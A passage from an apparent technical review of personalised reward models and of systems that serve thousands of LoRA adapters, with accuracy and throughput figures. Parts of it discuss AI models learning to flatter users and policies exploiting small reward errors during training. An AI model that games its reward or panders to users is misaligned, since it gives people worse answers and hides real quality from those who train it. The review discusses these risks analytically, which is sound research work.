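| Skywork 8B, single reward model | 64.4 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
| Skywork 8B, LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Skywork 8B, MRM | 64.9 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, single reward model | 60.1 | 60.2 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, LoRe | 60.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
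| Qwen3 0.6B, VRF | 61.8 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 62.4 |

LoRe has no advantage on PRISM and gains less than a point on the summaries. The newer methods beat the single model by 0.5 to 2.0 points, and they do about as well for unseen users as for those in the training data. With 100 pairs per worker, MRM scored 68.8% on the summaries and the single model scored 67.8%.

Cai and colleagues emphasise higher figures for MRM, 65.3% on PRISM and 69.7% on the summaries, but they obtained these with features from a newer version of the Skywork model. Most of the methods they compared it with used features from the older version, so the table also includes MRM's results with that version. On PRISM, the newer features raised MRM's score almost as much as the change of method did.

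MRM also needed only two basis directions, so eight bytes per user would be enough. Adding more directions brought no noticeable improvement, either because people's preferences in these datasets differ in very few ways or because a handful of labels per person is too few to detect other differences.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for unusual users. On PRISM, MRM was right 37.9% of the time for the worst-served tenth of users. When Cai and colleagues removed the extra emphasis on difficult users, the figure was 37.5% for training users. Much of this shortfall may be due to chance. If every user had 15 test pairs and the model were equally accurate for all users, the worst tenth would still score about 43%.

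Results are much better with simulated users. Lee and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset whose users are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. When most users' preferences came almost entirely from one reward model, VRF scored 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for the single model. But these simulated preferences are weighted sums by construction, so the results don't show whether real people's preferences can be represented that way, as a reward basis requires.

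### Testing the personal weights separately

A personalised method can beat a single reward model because it learned a better shared score, even if its personal weights do nothing. Eldagla and colleagues designed reward basis decomposition (RBD) to tell these apart. It splits the weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is shared by all users, and δ_u is how user u differs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model, so the change in accuracy measures how much personalisation contributed.

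This test used Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, with 200 people and a median of 225 pairs per person. RBD was 3.0 points more accurate than the original reward model. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from the shared part. LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the original model. It overfitted, getting 99.5% of its training pairs right but only about 61% of new ones.

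The researchers then fitted personal weights for 60 unseen users, in each case from a small number of pairs:

| Pairs per user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Personal weights never helped, and with the fewest pairs they probably fitted noise. On PRISM, too, RBD found no reliable benefit from personal weights.

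RBD can detect strong personal preferences. In a synthetic dataset where users often wanted opposite things, a single shared direction was right 52% of the time and each user's own direction 91%. Eldagla and colleagues also added an artificial preference to the PRISM features, with opposite signs for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, personal directions were right 88% of the time and a shared one 57%. People in the real data therefore probably don't split into groups with strong, opposite preferences along a direction these features capture, though there could still be weaker differences.

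This result seems to conflict with the gains from MRM and VRF, but those gains are small and the methods differ. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their whole base model, which could create features that a frozen model lacks. Cai and colleagues found that MRM's accuracy on unseen users rose with the number of labels from each user, which suggests that its personal weights contribute to the gain. Neither group reports replacing the personal weights with shared ones after training. That test would show how much of the gain comes from the personal weights.

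### Weights that change with the prompt

The same person may want a short recipe and a long answer to a legal question, but LoRe's weights are the same for every prompt. In Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, a small network called a router chooses the weights from the prompt instead. The modules are separate reward heads, or experts, on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the score is

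r(x, y) = sum over k of π_k(x) · r_k(x, y)

where r_k is the score from expert k and π_k(x) is the weight that the router assigns to it.

With ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly, and the experts learned to give similar scores. Wang and colleagues added penalties to make the router pick few experts for each prompt but use all the experts across a batch, and to keep the experts' scores uncorrelated. On questions from Reddit, the average correlation between experts fell from 0.59 to 0.01. The experts also specialised in subjects such as cooking or fiction without being trained on subject labels. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, partly because the router often failed to choose the best expert.

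Specialised experts were easier to recombine. Updating only the router on 50 examples raised their accuracy on RPR, a personalisation benchmark, by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for experts trained without the penalties. Personal weights produced a far smaller gain on PRISM. The difference between the RPR and PRISM results suggests that separate modules help most when the desired behaviour clearly changes between goals, and less when the task is to find small differences between people from a few labels.

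### Combining policies trained for different rewards

A personal reward model can only rank responses, so something else has to produce them. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from one policy and keeps the one the user's reward model ranks highest. Lee and colleagues found that VRF improved win rates more than the other methods they tested, even for users with only three to five labelled pairs. VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, excluding the pass through the base model, while methods that fit the weights by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds. The win rates are harder to interpret, because the original users aren't available to judge the new responses and, as Bose and colleagues point out, model judges tend to favour majority tastes.

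Training a policy for every user would be far too expensive. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, and Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, instead train one policy for each reward and average the policies' weights. With LoRA policies on one base, the combined matrix for user u is

W_u = W + w_1·A_1B_1 + w_2·A_2B_2 + … + w_K·A_KB_K

With ten policies, each user still needs only ten weights. A server can leave the adapters unmerged and add their corrections in those proportions. If each adapter has rank 8, this adds about 4% to the arithmetic at each adapted matrix.

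The developer has to average the products AB, because averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately can fail badly. If A_2 = −A_1 and B_2 = −B_1, the two adapters have the same effect, because the minus signs cancel. But the A matrices average to zero, and so do the B matrices, so the combined adapter does nothing. The policies also need to start from the same base, because a policy adapter, like a reward adapter, fits only the weights it was trained on.

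Even correct averaging may miss the best compromise. Imagine a policy with only two weights, a and b, and two rewards:

- reward 1 = −(a − 1)² − 4b²
- reward 2 = −4a² − (b − 1)²

The best policy for reward 1 is (1, 0), and the best for reward 2 is (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both rewards. A policy trained directly on the average of the two rewards would reach (0.2, 0.2) and score −0.8 on both. No mixture of the two original policies can reach this point, because the coordinates of every mixture sum to 1. If both rewards fell equally fast in every direction, averaging the policies would give the best policy for the averaged reward. Interpolation is therefore safer when the rewards are sensitive to similar changes in the weights, and direct training is more useful when each reward is sensitive to changes that affect the other less.

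Bose and colleagues think LoRe would combine well with these methods, which otherwise need somebody to specify the rewards and each user's weights. They did not train any policies to test the combination, and Cai and colleagues also measured only reward-model accuracy. RBD would be harder to combine with policy averaging because it allows negative weights. For example, subtracting the adapter of a policy trained to be brief may not produce good detailed answers, since its training did not determine what the opposite change would do.

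### Personal taste and common limits

The case for personal rewards is that a single reward model applies the majority's preferences to everyone, as in the example of brief and detailed answers. People in 75 countries may reasonably want different things from a discussion of religion or family life. Bose and colleagues prefer individual weights partly because grouping people by nationality or age would still miss differences within each group.

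The main objection to personal reward models is that people may reward answers that are bad for them or for others. If a user always prefers to hear agreement, a personal reward model can learn to favour flattery, with no other users' labels to counteract it. Cai and colleagues warn that personal rewards could reinforce a user's biases and conflict with shared safety rules. They also expect policies to exploit these rewards more easily because each one is trained on little data. LoRe's overfitting on Community Alignment supports this last concern. None of these studies measured whether personal rewards increase flattery or harmful answers. A single shared reward model doesn't necessarily prevent flattery either, because most labellers may like it.

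In a measurement relevant to common limits, Eldagla and colleagues compared scoring directions with concept directions obtained from pairs of contrasting texts. The original reward head had a cosine similarity of 0.42 with safety and −0.40 with sycophancy, so it tended to favour safe text and disfavour flattery. The shared direction that RBD learned from users' preferences had similarities of 0.03 and −0.03, no stronger than a random direction might have. This suggests that fitting a reward to user preferences can weaken the original model's safeguards even before any personalisation. The evidence is weak, however, because the old and new scores still had a correlation of 0.75 on Community Alignment, and concept directions can change with the model that writes the texts.

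The rule for combining scores also affects which shared limits hold for every user. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so if every basis direction scores a harmful response below a safe one, every user's reward model will too. RBD allows negative weights, so it lacks that guarantee. With one basis direction, 13 of its 1,000 fitted users had a negative total weight, which reversed every ranking for those users. Negative weights let RBD represent opposite tastes with a single direction, but they also let a few noisy labels reverse a shared judgement.

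Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs, but MRM does not include one. Such a model would have to stay outside the personal weighted sum, because a user's weight on a safety direction could otherwise fall to zero.

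## S-LoRA: serving two thousand adapters from one GPU

A company that offers each customer a separate policy, or scores responses against many goals, may need thousands of adapters but be unable to give each its own GPU. Sheng and colleagues designed S-LoRA for this situation. It stored 2,000 rank-8 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one machine and served them from a single GPU at 7.6 requests per second, compared with 8.1 when there were only five adapters.

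### The cost of merging

Each merged adapter needs its own 13.5 GB copy of Llama 7B, so an 80 GB GPU can hold at most five merged models. Five copies leave 12.5 GB for the KV cache, enough for about 24,000 tokens in total. A single copy leaves 66.5 GB, enough for about 127,000 tokens.

Merging also prevents the server from batching requests for different adapters, so those requests can't share a single read of the weights during decode. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) timed decode steps for one request and for a batch of 32. With short sequences, a step took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for the batch, so the batch produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer sequences, the times were 17 and 34 milliseconds, and the advantage fell to 16 times because the GPU also has to read a separate KV cache for each request. A server gets none of this benefit if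 each of the 32 requests needs a different merged model.

Swapping merged adapters in and out of a single copy of the base model saves memory, but requests for different adapters can't be batched together. Sheng and colleagues compared this approach with unmerged adapters on a 24 GB GPU. Merging was faster with one adapter, since the server merges once and then has no extra work. With more than two adapters it was slower, partly because the GPU was underused during each switch.

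### Batching requests for different adapters

S-LoRA and Punica, which two groups developed at about the same time, leave the adapters unmerged. The server multiplies the inputs from all requests by W in one operation, then adds each request's own correction, xAB.

Keeping the adapters separate from the base weights reduces the amount of data the GPU has to read. Suppose a batch has 32 requests, each for a different rank-8 adapter. In each decode step the GPU reads 13.5 GB of base weights and 0.54 GB of adapter weights, 4% more than for the base alone. With 32 merged models it would have to read 432 GB. The advantage shrinks as adapters grow. At rank 64, 32 adapters add 4.3 GB, or 32%.

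The difficulty is computing many small corrections efficiently. A simple loop handles one adapter at a time and leaves most of the GPU idle. Standard routines can process matrices in a batch, but the matrices must be the same size and sit in one block of memory. The server would have to copy the adapters into such a block and pad the smaller ones with zeros. For a batch with equal numbers of adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, padding them all to 64 would more than double the arithmetic.

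Chen and colleagues wrote a new GPU routine, or kernel, for adapters of equal rank. It works as follows:

1. The server orders the batch so that requests for the same adapter are next to each other, and records where each group ends.
2. The kernel multiplies each group by its own A, which reduces 4,096 numbers per token to 16 at rank 16.
3. The kernel multiplies the result by B and adds it to the output of the base layer.

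Multiplying by A produces too few outputs to keep the GPU busy if each processing unit computes different ones. The kernel therefore divides the 4,096 inputs among the units and adds up their partial results. Multiplying by B produces thousands of outputs, so the kernel divides those among the units instead.

For a single request, the correction took about 42 microseconds at every rank from 8 to 64. For 64 requests with 64 different adapters, it took 72 microseconds at rank 8 and 118 at rank 64. When some or all of the 64 requests shared adapters, the time stayed between 42 and 45 microseconds. These differences barely affected the time for a whole layer, because attention and the multiplication by W take much longer than the correction.

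Chen and colleagues then generated answers to 1,000 requests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using rank-16 adapters on all the weight matrices and batches of up to 32. Punica produced about 1,044 tokens per second whether the requests all used one adapter or each used a different one. The serving program vLLM, running the base model with no adapter, produced 1,140, so the adapters reduced throughput by about 8%.

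Punica's best-known result, 12 times the throughput of existing systems, depends on the mix of requests. The other systems could batch only requests for the same adapter, so they processed requests one at a time when each used a different adapter. When all the requests used the same adapter, Punica was slightly slower than vLLM.

Since speed hardly depends on which adapters are in a batch, Punica can send a new request to any GPU that holds the base model. It chooses the busiest one that still has room, leaving others idle so the operator can release them. If the adapter isn't already on that GPU, copying it from main memory takes about 2 milliseconds. A decode step takes about 30 milliseconds, so the adapter arrives before the next step starts.

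### One memory pool for adapters and conversations

S-LoRA keeps all its adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only the ones the current batch needs. While that batch is decoding, the server uses the queue of waiting requests to predict which adapters the next batch will need and loads them in advance.

Constant loading and unloading tends to break up GPU memory. Adapters differ in rank and conversations differ in length, so removing them leaves gaps of different sizes. The server can then have enough free memory in total for a new adapter but no single gap large enough to hold it.

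S-LoRA avoids this by dividing the memory into equal pages, which don't have to be next to each other, and storing both adapters and the KV cache in them. Both consist of lists of the same length. In Llama 7B, a key or a value is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the A and B matrices of a rank-R adapter each consist of R such lists. Each page holds one list, which takes 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

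The page count also gives an exchange rate between adapters and conversation. In each layer, a token needs two pages, one for its key and one for its value. An adapter on the four attention matrices has four A matrices and four B matrices, so it needs 8R pages per layer. The number of tokens it displaces is therefore

8R / 2 = 4R

which is 256 tokens at rank 64, compared with 32 at rank 8. In a newer model whose cache took a quarter of the space, a 17 MB adapter would displace 128 tokens instead of 32. Adapters would then use a larger share of the memory that a server needs for its conversations.

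Sheng and colleagues also wrote two kernels that read adapters of different ranks directly from scattered pages, without padding. One handles prefill, when each request has many tokens. The other handles decode and is a modified version of an early Punica kernel. Removing the shared pool reduced throughput noticeably, and also replacing the kernels with padding and a standard routine reduced it much further.

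### Stored, resident and active adapters

S-LoRA serves 2,000 adapters from one GPU without keeping them all in GPU memory, where they would take up about half of the space available for the KV cache. An 80 GB GPU has 66.5 GB left after the base model is loaded, and 2,000 adapters of 17 MB each would use 34 GB of it. Some 3,900 adapters would fill the space, leaving no room for a KV cache, so the server could not generate responses with any of them.

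S-LoRA puts those 34 GB in main memory instead. Its capacity is easier to understand with separate names for three counts:

- **Stored adapters** are all those the server can offer. Main memory sets the limit in S-LoRA.
- **Resident adapters** are those in GPU memory at a given moment, including any that the server has loaded in advance.
- **Active adapters** are those that at least one request in the current batch is using. There can't be more of them than there are requests.

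Far fewer than 2,000 adapters are active at once. In the main tests, requests averaged 260 tokens of input and 260 of output, so a request near its end typically fills 520 tokens of cache. A GPU with room for 127,000 tokens can hold about 244 such requests if they need no adapters, about 230 if each needs its own rank-8 adapter, and about 163 if each needs its own rank-64 adapter. These estimates ignore the memory for activations, so the real limits are somewhat lower.

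### Why throughput levels off

The table gives S-LoRA's throughput on an 80 GB A100, with rank-8 adapters and with an even mixture of ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64. The second column, calculated separately, gives the average number of adapters that would be active in a batch of 100 requests spread evenly over the stored adapters.

| Stored adapters | Active in a batch of 100 | Requests per second, rank 8 | Requests per second, mixed ranks |
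|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.05 | 7.48 |
| 100 | 63 | 7.99 | 7.29 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 7.64 | 6.69 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 7.61 | 6.71 |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 stored adapters barely changes throughput because nearly every request in the batch already has its own adapter. Storing more adapters in main memory then adds no work per batch for the GPU. Sheng and colleagues report that throughput levelled off at about 100 adapters in most of their experiments. In this one it levelled off later, after falling by another 4% at rank 8 and 8% with mixed ranks as the number of adapters rose from 100 to 1,000.

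Mixing adapter ranks reduced throughput more than adding adapters did. With 2,000 adapters stored, S-LoRA handled 12% fewer requests when the ranks were mixed than when every adapter was rank 8. The mixed adapters have an average rank of 30, so they average 63 MB each and need about 126 GB of main memory in total.

A server can also reduce the number of active adapters by prioritizing requests whose adapters are already in the batch. Sheng and colleagues found that this helped slightly, but it makes people who use rare adapters wait longer.

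Five merged copies of Llama 7B in vLLM handled 2.04 requests per second, about a quarter of S-LoRA's 8.05. They had less than a fifth of S-LoRA's cache space, and the server couldn't batch requests across copies. With 100 copies, which would need 1.35 TB, the GPU ran out of memory. The gap was much smaller where memory was less tight. With two adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model, S-LoRA handled 4.49 requests per second and the merged copies 3.83. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, could swap adapters between batches but handled only 0.88 requests per second with five adapters and 0.25 with 100, partly because it lacked the batching and memory management of a serving program.

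Sheng and colleagues had to use merged copies because vLLM did not support LoRA at the time. vLLM has since added support for many adapters, using techniques from S-LoRA. The fourfold advantage still measures the benefit of sharing the base model, but developers no longer have to choose between S-LoRA and merged copies in vLLM.

The tests with thousands of adapters used artificial traffic, with no input or output longer than 512 tokens. Longer conversations would take up more of the cache, so fewer requests would fit in a batch. Sheng and colleagues also replayed real traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, treating each model as an adapter. S-LoRA performed similarly, but this traffic covered only about 26 models and averaged 85 input tokens and 165 output tokens. The tests are therefore good evidence of how the mechanism scales to 2,000 adapters, but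 weaker evidence of how it would cope with real demand.

Neither group tested reward adapters, which would gain less speed from this kind of batching than policy adapters do. Scoring a finished response is the same work as prefill, and Chen and colleagues found that prefill already keeps the GPU fully busy, so its time grows in proportion to the number of requests. Scoring a 500-token response with five reward adapters means passing 2,500 tokens through the base, and batching them saves little time. Sharing a base still saves memory for reward adapters, as it does for policies.

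### LoRA Land

Predibase, a company that sells fine-tuning and serving, made a smaller collection of adapters available to the public. Its website served 25 fine-tuned Mistral 7B models to thousands of users from one 80 GB A100 (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA Land*). Each adapter had rank 8 and did one narrow job, such as classifying customer calls or writing headlines. The serving program, LoRAX, loads an adapter when a request for it arrives and handles requests for different adapters in the same batch. It can also move idle adapters to main memory or disk.

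At rank 8, the 25 adapters together need about 1 GB or less, so they could all stay in GPU memory. LoRA Land shows that batching across adapters works in a live application, but it barely tests S-LoRA's method of moving thousands of adapters in and out of that memory.

To measure the delay from switching, Zhao and colleagues sent requests with one token of input and one of output. These took 199 milliseconds with 100 users and 25 adapters, and 192 milliseconds with one user and no adapters. The researchers then sent more realistic requests, with 30 to 500 input tokens and 1 to 120 output tokens. The table gives the average time to complete one of these requests.

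| Users at the same time | Base model only | 25 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 s | 0.96 s |
| 5 | 1.17 s | 1.27 s |
| 10 | 1.36 s | 1.53 s |
| 20 | 2.00 s | 1.90 s |
| 50 | 2.98 s | 3.34 s |

Zhao and colleagues see no significant difference in response speed. The adapters were slower in four of the five rows, by up to 12%, but faster with 20 users, which can't be due to the adapters alone. Each run lasted two minutes and used random requests, so the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. The upper end is close to the 8% in Punica's test.

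The case for serving many adapters also depends on how well the specialised models perform. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ten base models on each of 31 tasks and scored every result from 0 to 1. The best model for each task averaged 0.756, compared with 0.661 for GPT-4. This favours the adapters because it picks the best of ten models for each task, which a service with one shared base can't do. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B alone averaged 0.732, still higher than GPT-4. However, GPT-4 did much better on broad tasks such as Python programming, where it scored 0.83 and the best adapter scored 0.43. The comparison used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with simple prompts, and it came from a company that sells adapters. The results support using small specialised models for narrow tasks with good training data, but they are weak evidence of how those models compare with current general models.

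### Compressing a collection of adapters

S-LoRA and Punica change how a server runs adapters without changing the adapters themselves, so apart from rounding, the answers should match those from merged models. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, accept small changes to the adapters in return for fitting many more of them on the GPU. Their method approximates every adapter in a group as

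A_i · B_i ≈ U · S_i · V

All the adapters share the two large matrices U and V, and only the small square matrix S_i is specific to adapter i. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an ordinary rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, while S_i has 256 if the shared basis has the same rank. The method fits the matrices by minimising the total squared difference between the original adapters and their approximations.

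One shared basis is too restrictive for a large and varied collection. At rank 16, every approximation is a combination of the same 256 building blocks. If 1,000 adapters of equal size have nothing in common, the approximation loses at least 74% of their total squared size, because 256 building blocks can cover at most 256 of the 1,000 independent directions. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues therefore sort the adapters into clusters and give each cluster its own U and V. With 25 clusters of 40 adapters, each cluster has more building blocks than adapters, so this limit no longer applies, though the approximation still isn't exact.

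For 1,024 adapters, the 25 pairs of shared matrices have 3.28 million weights in total per adapted matrix, and the small matrices have 0.26 million in total. The whole collection takes about as much memory as 27 ordinary adapters.

To measure how much compression reduced quality, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral 7B on 1,000 different text tasks and tested the compressed versions on ten of them. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. Across all 1,000 tasks, the uncompressed adapters raised the average score from 20.6 to 67.8. Compressed adapters kept at least 99% of the uncompressed ones' performance as long as the relative reconstruction error stayed below 0.6, but performance dropped quickly above that. Mild compression sometimes improved the scores slightly. A developer can check the reconstruction error before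 deployment without running the language model.

In the speed test, the compressed collection of more than 1,000 adapters handled 1.6 times as many requests as vLLM did with ordinary adapters. The compressed collection reached 80% of the throughput of a single merged adapter, which implies that vLLM with ordinary adapters reached about 50%. This seems to conflict with S-LoRA's result, where throughput fell by only about 5% when the number of adapters rose from five to 2,000.

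The test conditions probably explain most of the difference. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues generated only ten tokens per request, compared with an average of 260 in the S-LoRA tests, so the server had to load adapters far more often per token. They also limited vLLM to 28 resident adapters, to match the compressed collection's memory use. Those 28 adapters take up well under 1 GB. The researchers capped GPU memory at 32 GB, which left about 17 GB after loading the base model. A server using that space could have kept hundreds of adapters resident and loaded them less often. The 1.6-fold gain is therefore most relevant when outputs are short and memory is very tight, as when several small models share one phone or laptop.

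The speed test also used random adapters, because an adapter's values don't affect the timing. The results for quality and speed therefore come from separate experiments.

Compression can slightly change the behaviour of an adapter that has already passed a safety test, even if nobody retrains it. New adapters start out uncompressed, and Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues suggest rerunning the compression periodically to include them. Each rerun can change U and V, and with them the behaviour of every adapter in the cluster.

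The 99% figure may not carry over to reward adapters either. A small error in the weights can reverse the order of two responses with similar scores, and a policy in training would tend to exploit any new error that raises its reward. The risk is greater for an ensemble, because its warning signal comes from the differences between its members. A shared basis pulls adapters towards common directions, which works against the diversity term in UP-RLHF. Compressing the members together could make them agree more often without making them more accurate.

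## Clusters that serve hundreds of adapters of unequal size

S-LoRA decides which adapters to keep in one GPU's memory. A company with more traffic than one machine can handle must also decide which server should hold each adapter. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, examined a week of production traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company. The company was using over a thousand adapters, with hundreds on some base models. On one base model, five adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%.

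If every server held every adapter, any server could answer any request, but this would take a lot of main memory. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate how much for a 200-billion-parameter base model, which takes about 200 GB at 8 bits per weight. An adapter of 1% of that size takes 2 GB, so five hundred adapters take 1 TB on each server. Keeping the adapters at 16 bits doubles both adapter figures. The largest machines in their tests had 900 GiB of main memory, slightly less than 1 TB.

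### How one high-rank adapter slows a batch

Developers choose different ranks for different tasks, and a higher rank means more arithmetic. On Llama 7B with a 2,000-token prompt, prefill took 2.7 times as long with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 one. The difference was much smaller in decode, where reading from memory takes most of the time.

In a mixed batch, large adapters slow down requests that use small ones. A GPU divides a matrix multiplication into tiles, and the program fixes their size and number before the work starts. The early Punica kernel pads every adapter to the highest rank in the batch. With 31 requests at rank 8 and one at rank 128, this multiplies the arithmetic for the corrections by about 11. S-LoRA's kernels avoid some of the padding, but Jaiswal and colleagues report that the highest rank still determines how these kernels schedule the work.

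The researchers found that the 95th-percentile time to first token (exceeded by only the slowest 5% of requests) was 84% higher for rank-8 requests when they shared a server with rank-128 requests than when the server handled the same amount of purely rank-8 traffic. Some of the increase may come from queueing, since a slow prefill holds up the requests behind it. The effect should matter more for reward adapters than for policy adapters, because scoring a finished response is almost entirely prefill.

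### Placement and routing by rank

The researchers' system, LoRAServe, tries to put adapters of similar rank on the same server without overloading any server. At regular intervals, it

1. predicts each adapter's demand, in tokens per second, from recent traffic
2. divides the total demand at each rank by the number of tokens per second that one server can process at that rank within the latency limit
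3. gives each rank a number of servers in proportion to the result
4. packs the adapters onto those servers, and puts any left over on servers that already hold high-rank adapters
5. matches the new plan to the old one so that few adapters have to move.

Suppose four servers receive 21,000 tokens per second for rank-8 adapters and 2,800 for rank-128 adapters. If one server can process 10,000 tokens per second at rank 8 but only 4,000 at rank 128, the rank-8 adapters need 2.1 servers and the rank-128 adapters need 0.7. LoRAServe would give one server to the rank-128 adapters, even though they receive only 12% of the tokens, and three to the rank-8 adapters, so each server would run at 70% of its capacity.

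A popular adapter can sit on several servers, with the router sending, for example, 70% of its requests to one and 30% to another. If the chosen server doesn't have the adapter, it copies the adapter from another server's memory over a fast network, which takes about as long as loading it from local main memory. Each server therefore stores only the adapters it needs. Toppings, an earlier system that keeps every adapter on every server, needed up to 16 times as much space.

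Jaiswal and colleagues tested LoRAServe on real A100 servers, usually four, with Llama 7B as the main model. Within the latency limit, it handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA with adapters assigned to servers at random, which resembles the company's own setup. Much of this gain probably comes from balancing the load, because a fixed assignment overloads some servers when demand shifts. Toppings balances the load request by request, and LoRAServe outperformed it by at most 20%. This comparison better shows how much grouping adapters by rank helps, but it may not isolate that effect, because the researchers describe Toppings as rank-aware in one place and as ignoring rank in another.

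The production trace contained about 250,000 requests for only five adapters. To simulate a larger collection, the researchers split these requests among 50, 100 or 200 adapter names. The results show how LoRAServe performs under real arrival times and request lengths, but the demand for most adapters was artificial. In a separate test, capacity grew in proportion to the number of servers, from 32 requests per second on four servers to 96 on twelve.

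### Larger adapters on newer base models

Many newer models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An adapter that covers every expert needs separate A and B matrices for each one. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, compare the sizes of rank-64 adapters on different base models:

| Base model | Experts per layer | Base (GB) | Adapter (GB) | Adapter / base |
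|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 16 | 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 140 | 1.05 | 0.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 | 1.69 | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 40 | 1.58 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 128 | 60 | 6.18 | 10.3% |

The Qwen model's adapter is so large because its experts are small. Each expert matrix is 2,048 by 768, so a rank-64 adapter adds 64 × (2,048 + 768) = 180,224 weights, or about 11% of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same rank adds 3%. Each token uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer, but the server has to keep the adapter weights for all 128 available because the next token might use any of them.

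One of these 6.18 GB adapters takes as much memory as about 70,000 tokens of conversation on the same model. Long contexts leave less memory for adapters. Yu, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PLoRA* that serving 1,000 adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model with 4,000-token contexts takes over 1.3 TB, including the KV cache, which is more than 16 times the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

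When GPU memory is full, a request for an adapter that isn't loaded has to wait until other requests finish and free space. Copying the adapter is fairly quick, taking about 34 milliseconds for a 1.69 GB Mixtral adapter at 50 GB per second. But Chen, Ruan and colleagues tested S-LoRA's method with 256 such adapters on eight Hopper GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and the 95th-percentile wait reached hundreds of seconds when only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory. The GPUs also ran smaller batches than they could have handled, because the waiting requests could not join.

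### Adapters beside a low-precision base

Storing the base at 8 or 4 bits per weight makes each decode step faster, but the adapters usually stay at 16 bits and run as separate small operations, so they add proportionally more latency. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using part of a newer Blackwell GPU. One rank-64 adapter added 16% to the latency of a single request with a 16-bit base, 26% with an 8-bit base and 43% with a 4-bit base.

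Merging the adapter would remove this delay but could also erase what it learned. A low-precision format can represent only certain values. If those values are 0.1 apart and an adapter changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.33, rounding returns it to 0.30. An update is kept only if it moves the weight by more than half the gap between values, and many fine-tuning updates are smaller than that.

### Four remedies and their evidence

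InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs, and EpiLoRA combines the adapters' arithmetic with the base model's. *LoRAForge* (Li and Voigt, 2026) shrinks the adapters. PLoRA is a design for a memory device that would do the adapter's arithmetic where the weights are stored. The table gives each system's main speed result and the baseline it was compared with.

| System | Hardware | Compared with | Result |
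|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniLoRA | 8 or 16 real Hopper GPUs | S-LoRA's method in vLLM | 3.05 times the requests within latency limits |
| LoRAForge | real AMD MI250X; real Nvidia GH200 | original adapters in SGLang | 1.59 and 1.92 times the tokens per second |
| EpiLoRA | real Hopper GPUs | vLLM's fastest settings | 12 to 24% less time per token for one request |
| PLoRA | simulated memory devices with an H100 | S-LoRA on a real H100 | 6.6 times lower decode latency |

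InfiniLoRA keeps the adapters on separate GPUs from the base model. At each expert layer, the base GPUs send the tokens' internal states to the adapter GPUs, which compute xAB and return it while the base GPUs compute xW. This exchange adds little delay if it finishes before the base GPUs have computed xW. With a batch of 128 and the best layout of eight adapter GPUs, the exchange took 494 microseconds, about as long as the base computation, which took 492. With a batch of 256, the exchange took 846 microseconds, too long to finish during the base computation, which took 763.

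In one test, separating the adapters without other changes raised the 95th-percentile wait for the first token from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds. InfiniLoRA became faster only after its designers overlapped the exchange with other work and sped up loading and computation. The full system's total throughput averaged only 7.3% higher than S-LoRA's, so the threefold gain mostly reflects shorter waits for memory. The tests used random model weights and artificial traffic, and covered only adapters on the experts. Operators have to restart or reconfigure the system if a GPU fails.

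LoRAForge compresses each adapter separately, unlike the shared matrices in *Compress then Serve*. It breaks every correction AB into directions and ranks them across the whole collection by

σ² / (h + d)

Here σ is the strength of a direction, and h + d is the number of weights needed to store it for an h by d matrix. LoRAForge keeps a minimum number of directions for every matrix, then adds the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the size limit. Li and Voigt cut 85 trained adapters to about 7.7% of their original size. Average scores fell from 70.2 to 69.4 for 50 adapters on a Qwen model and from 71.1 to 69.9 for 35 on a Llama model. Shared matrices within the same size limit scored 62.5 on the Qwen model and 67.2 on the Llama model.

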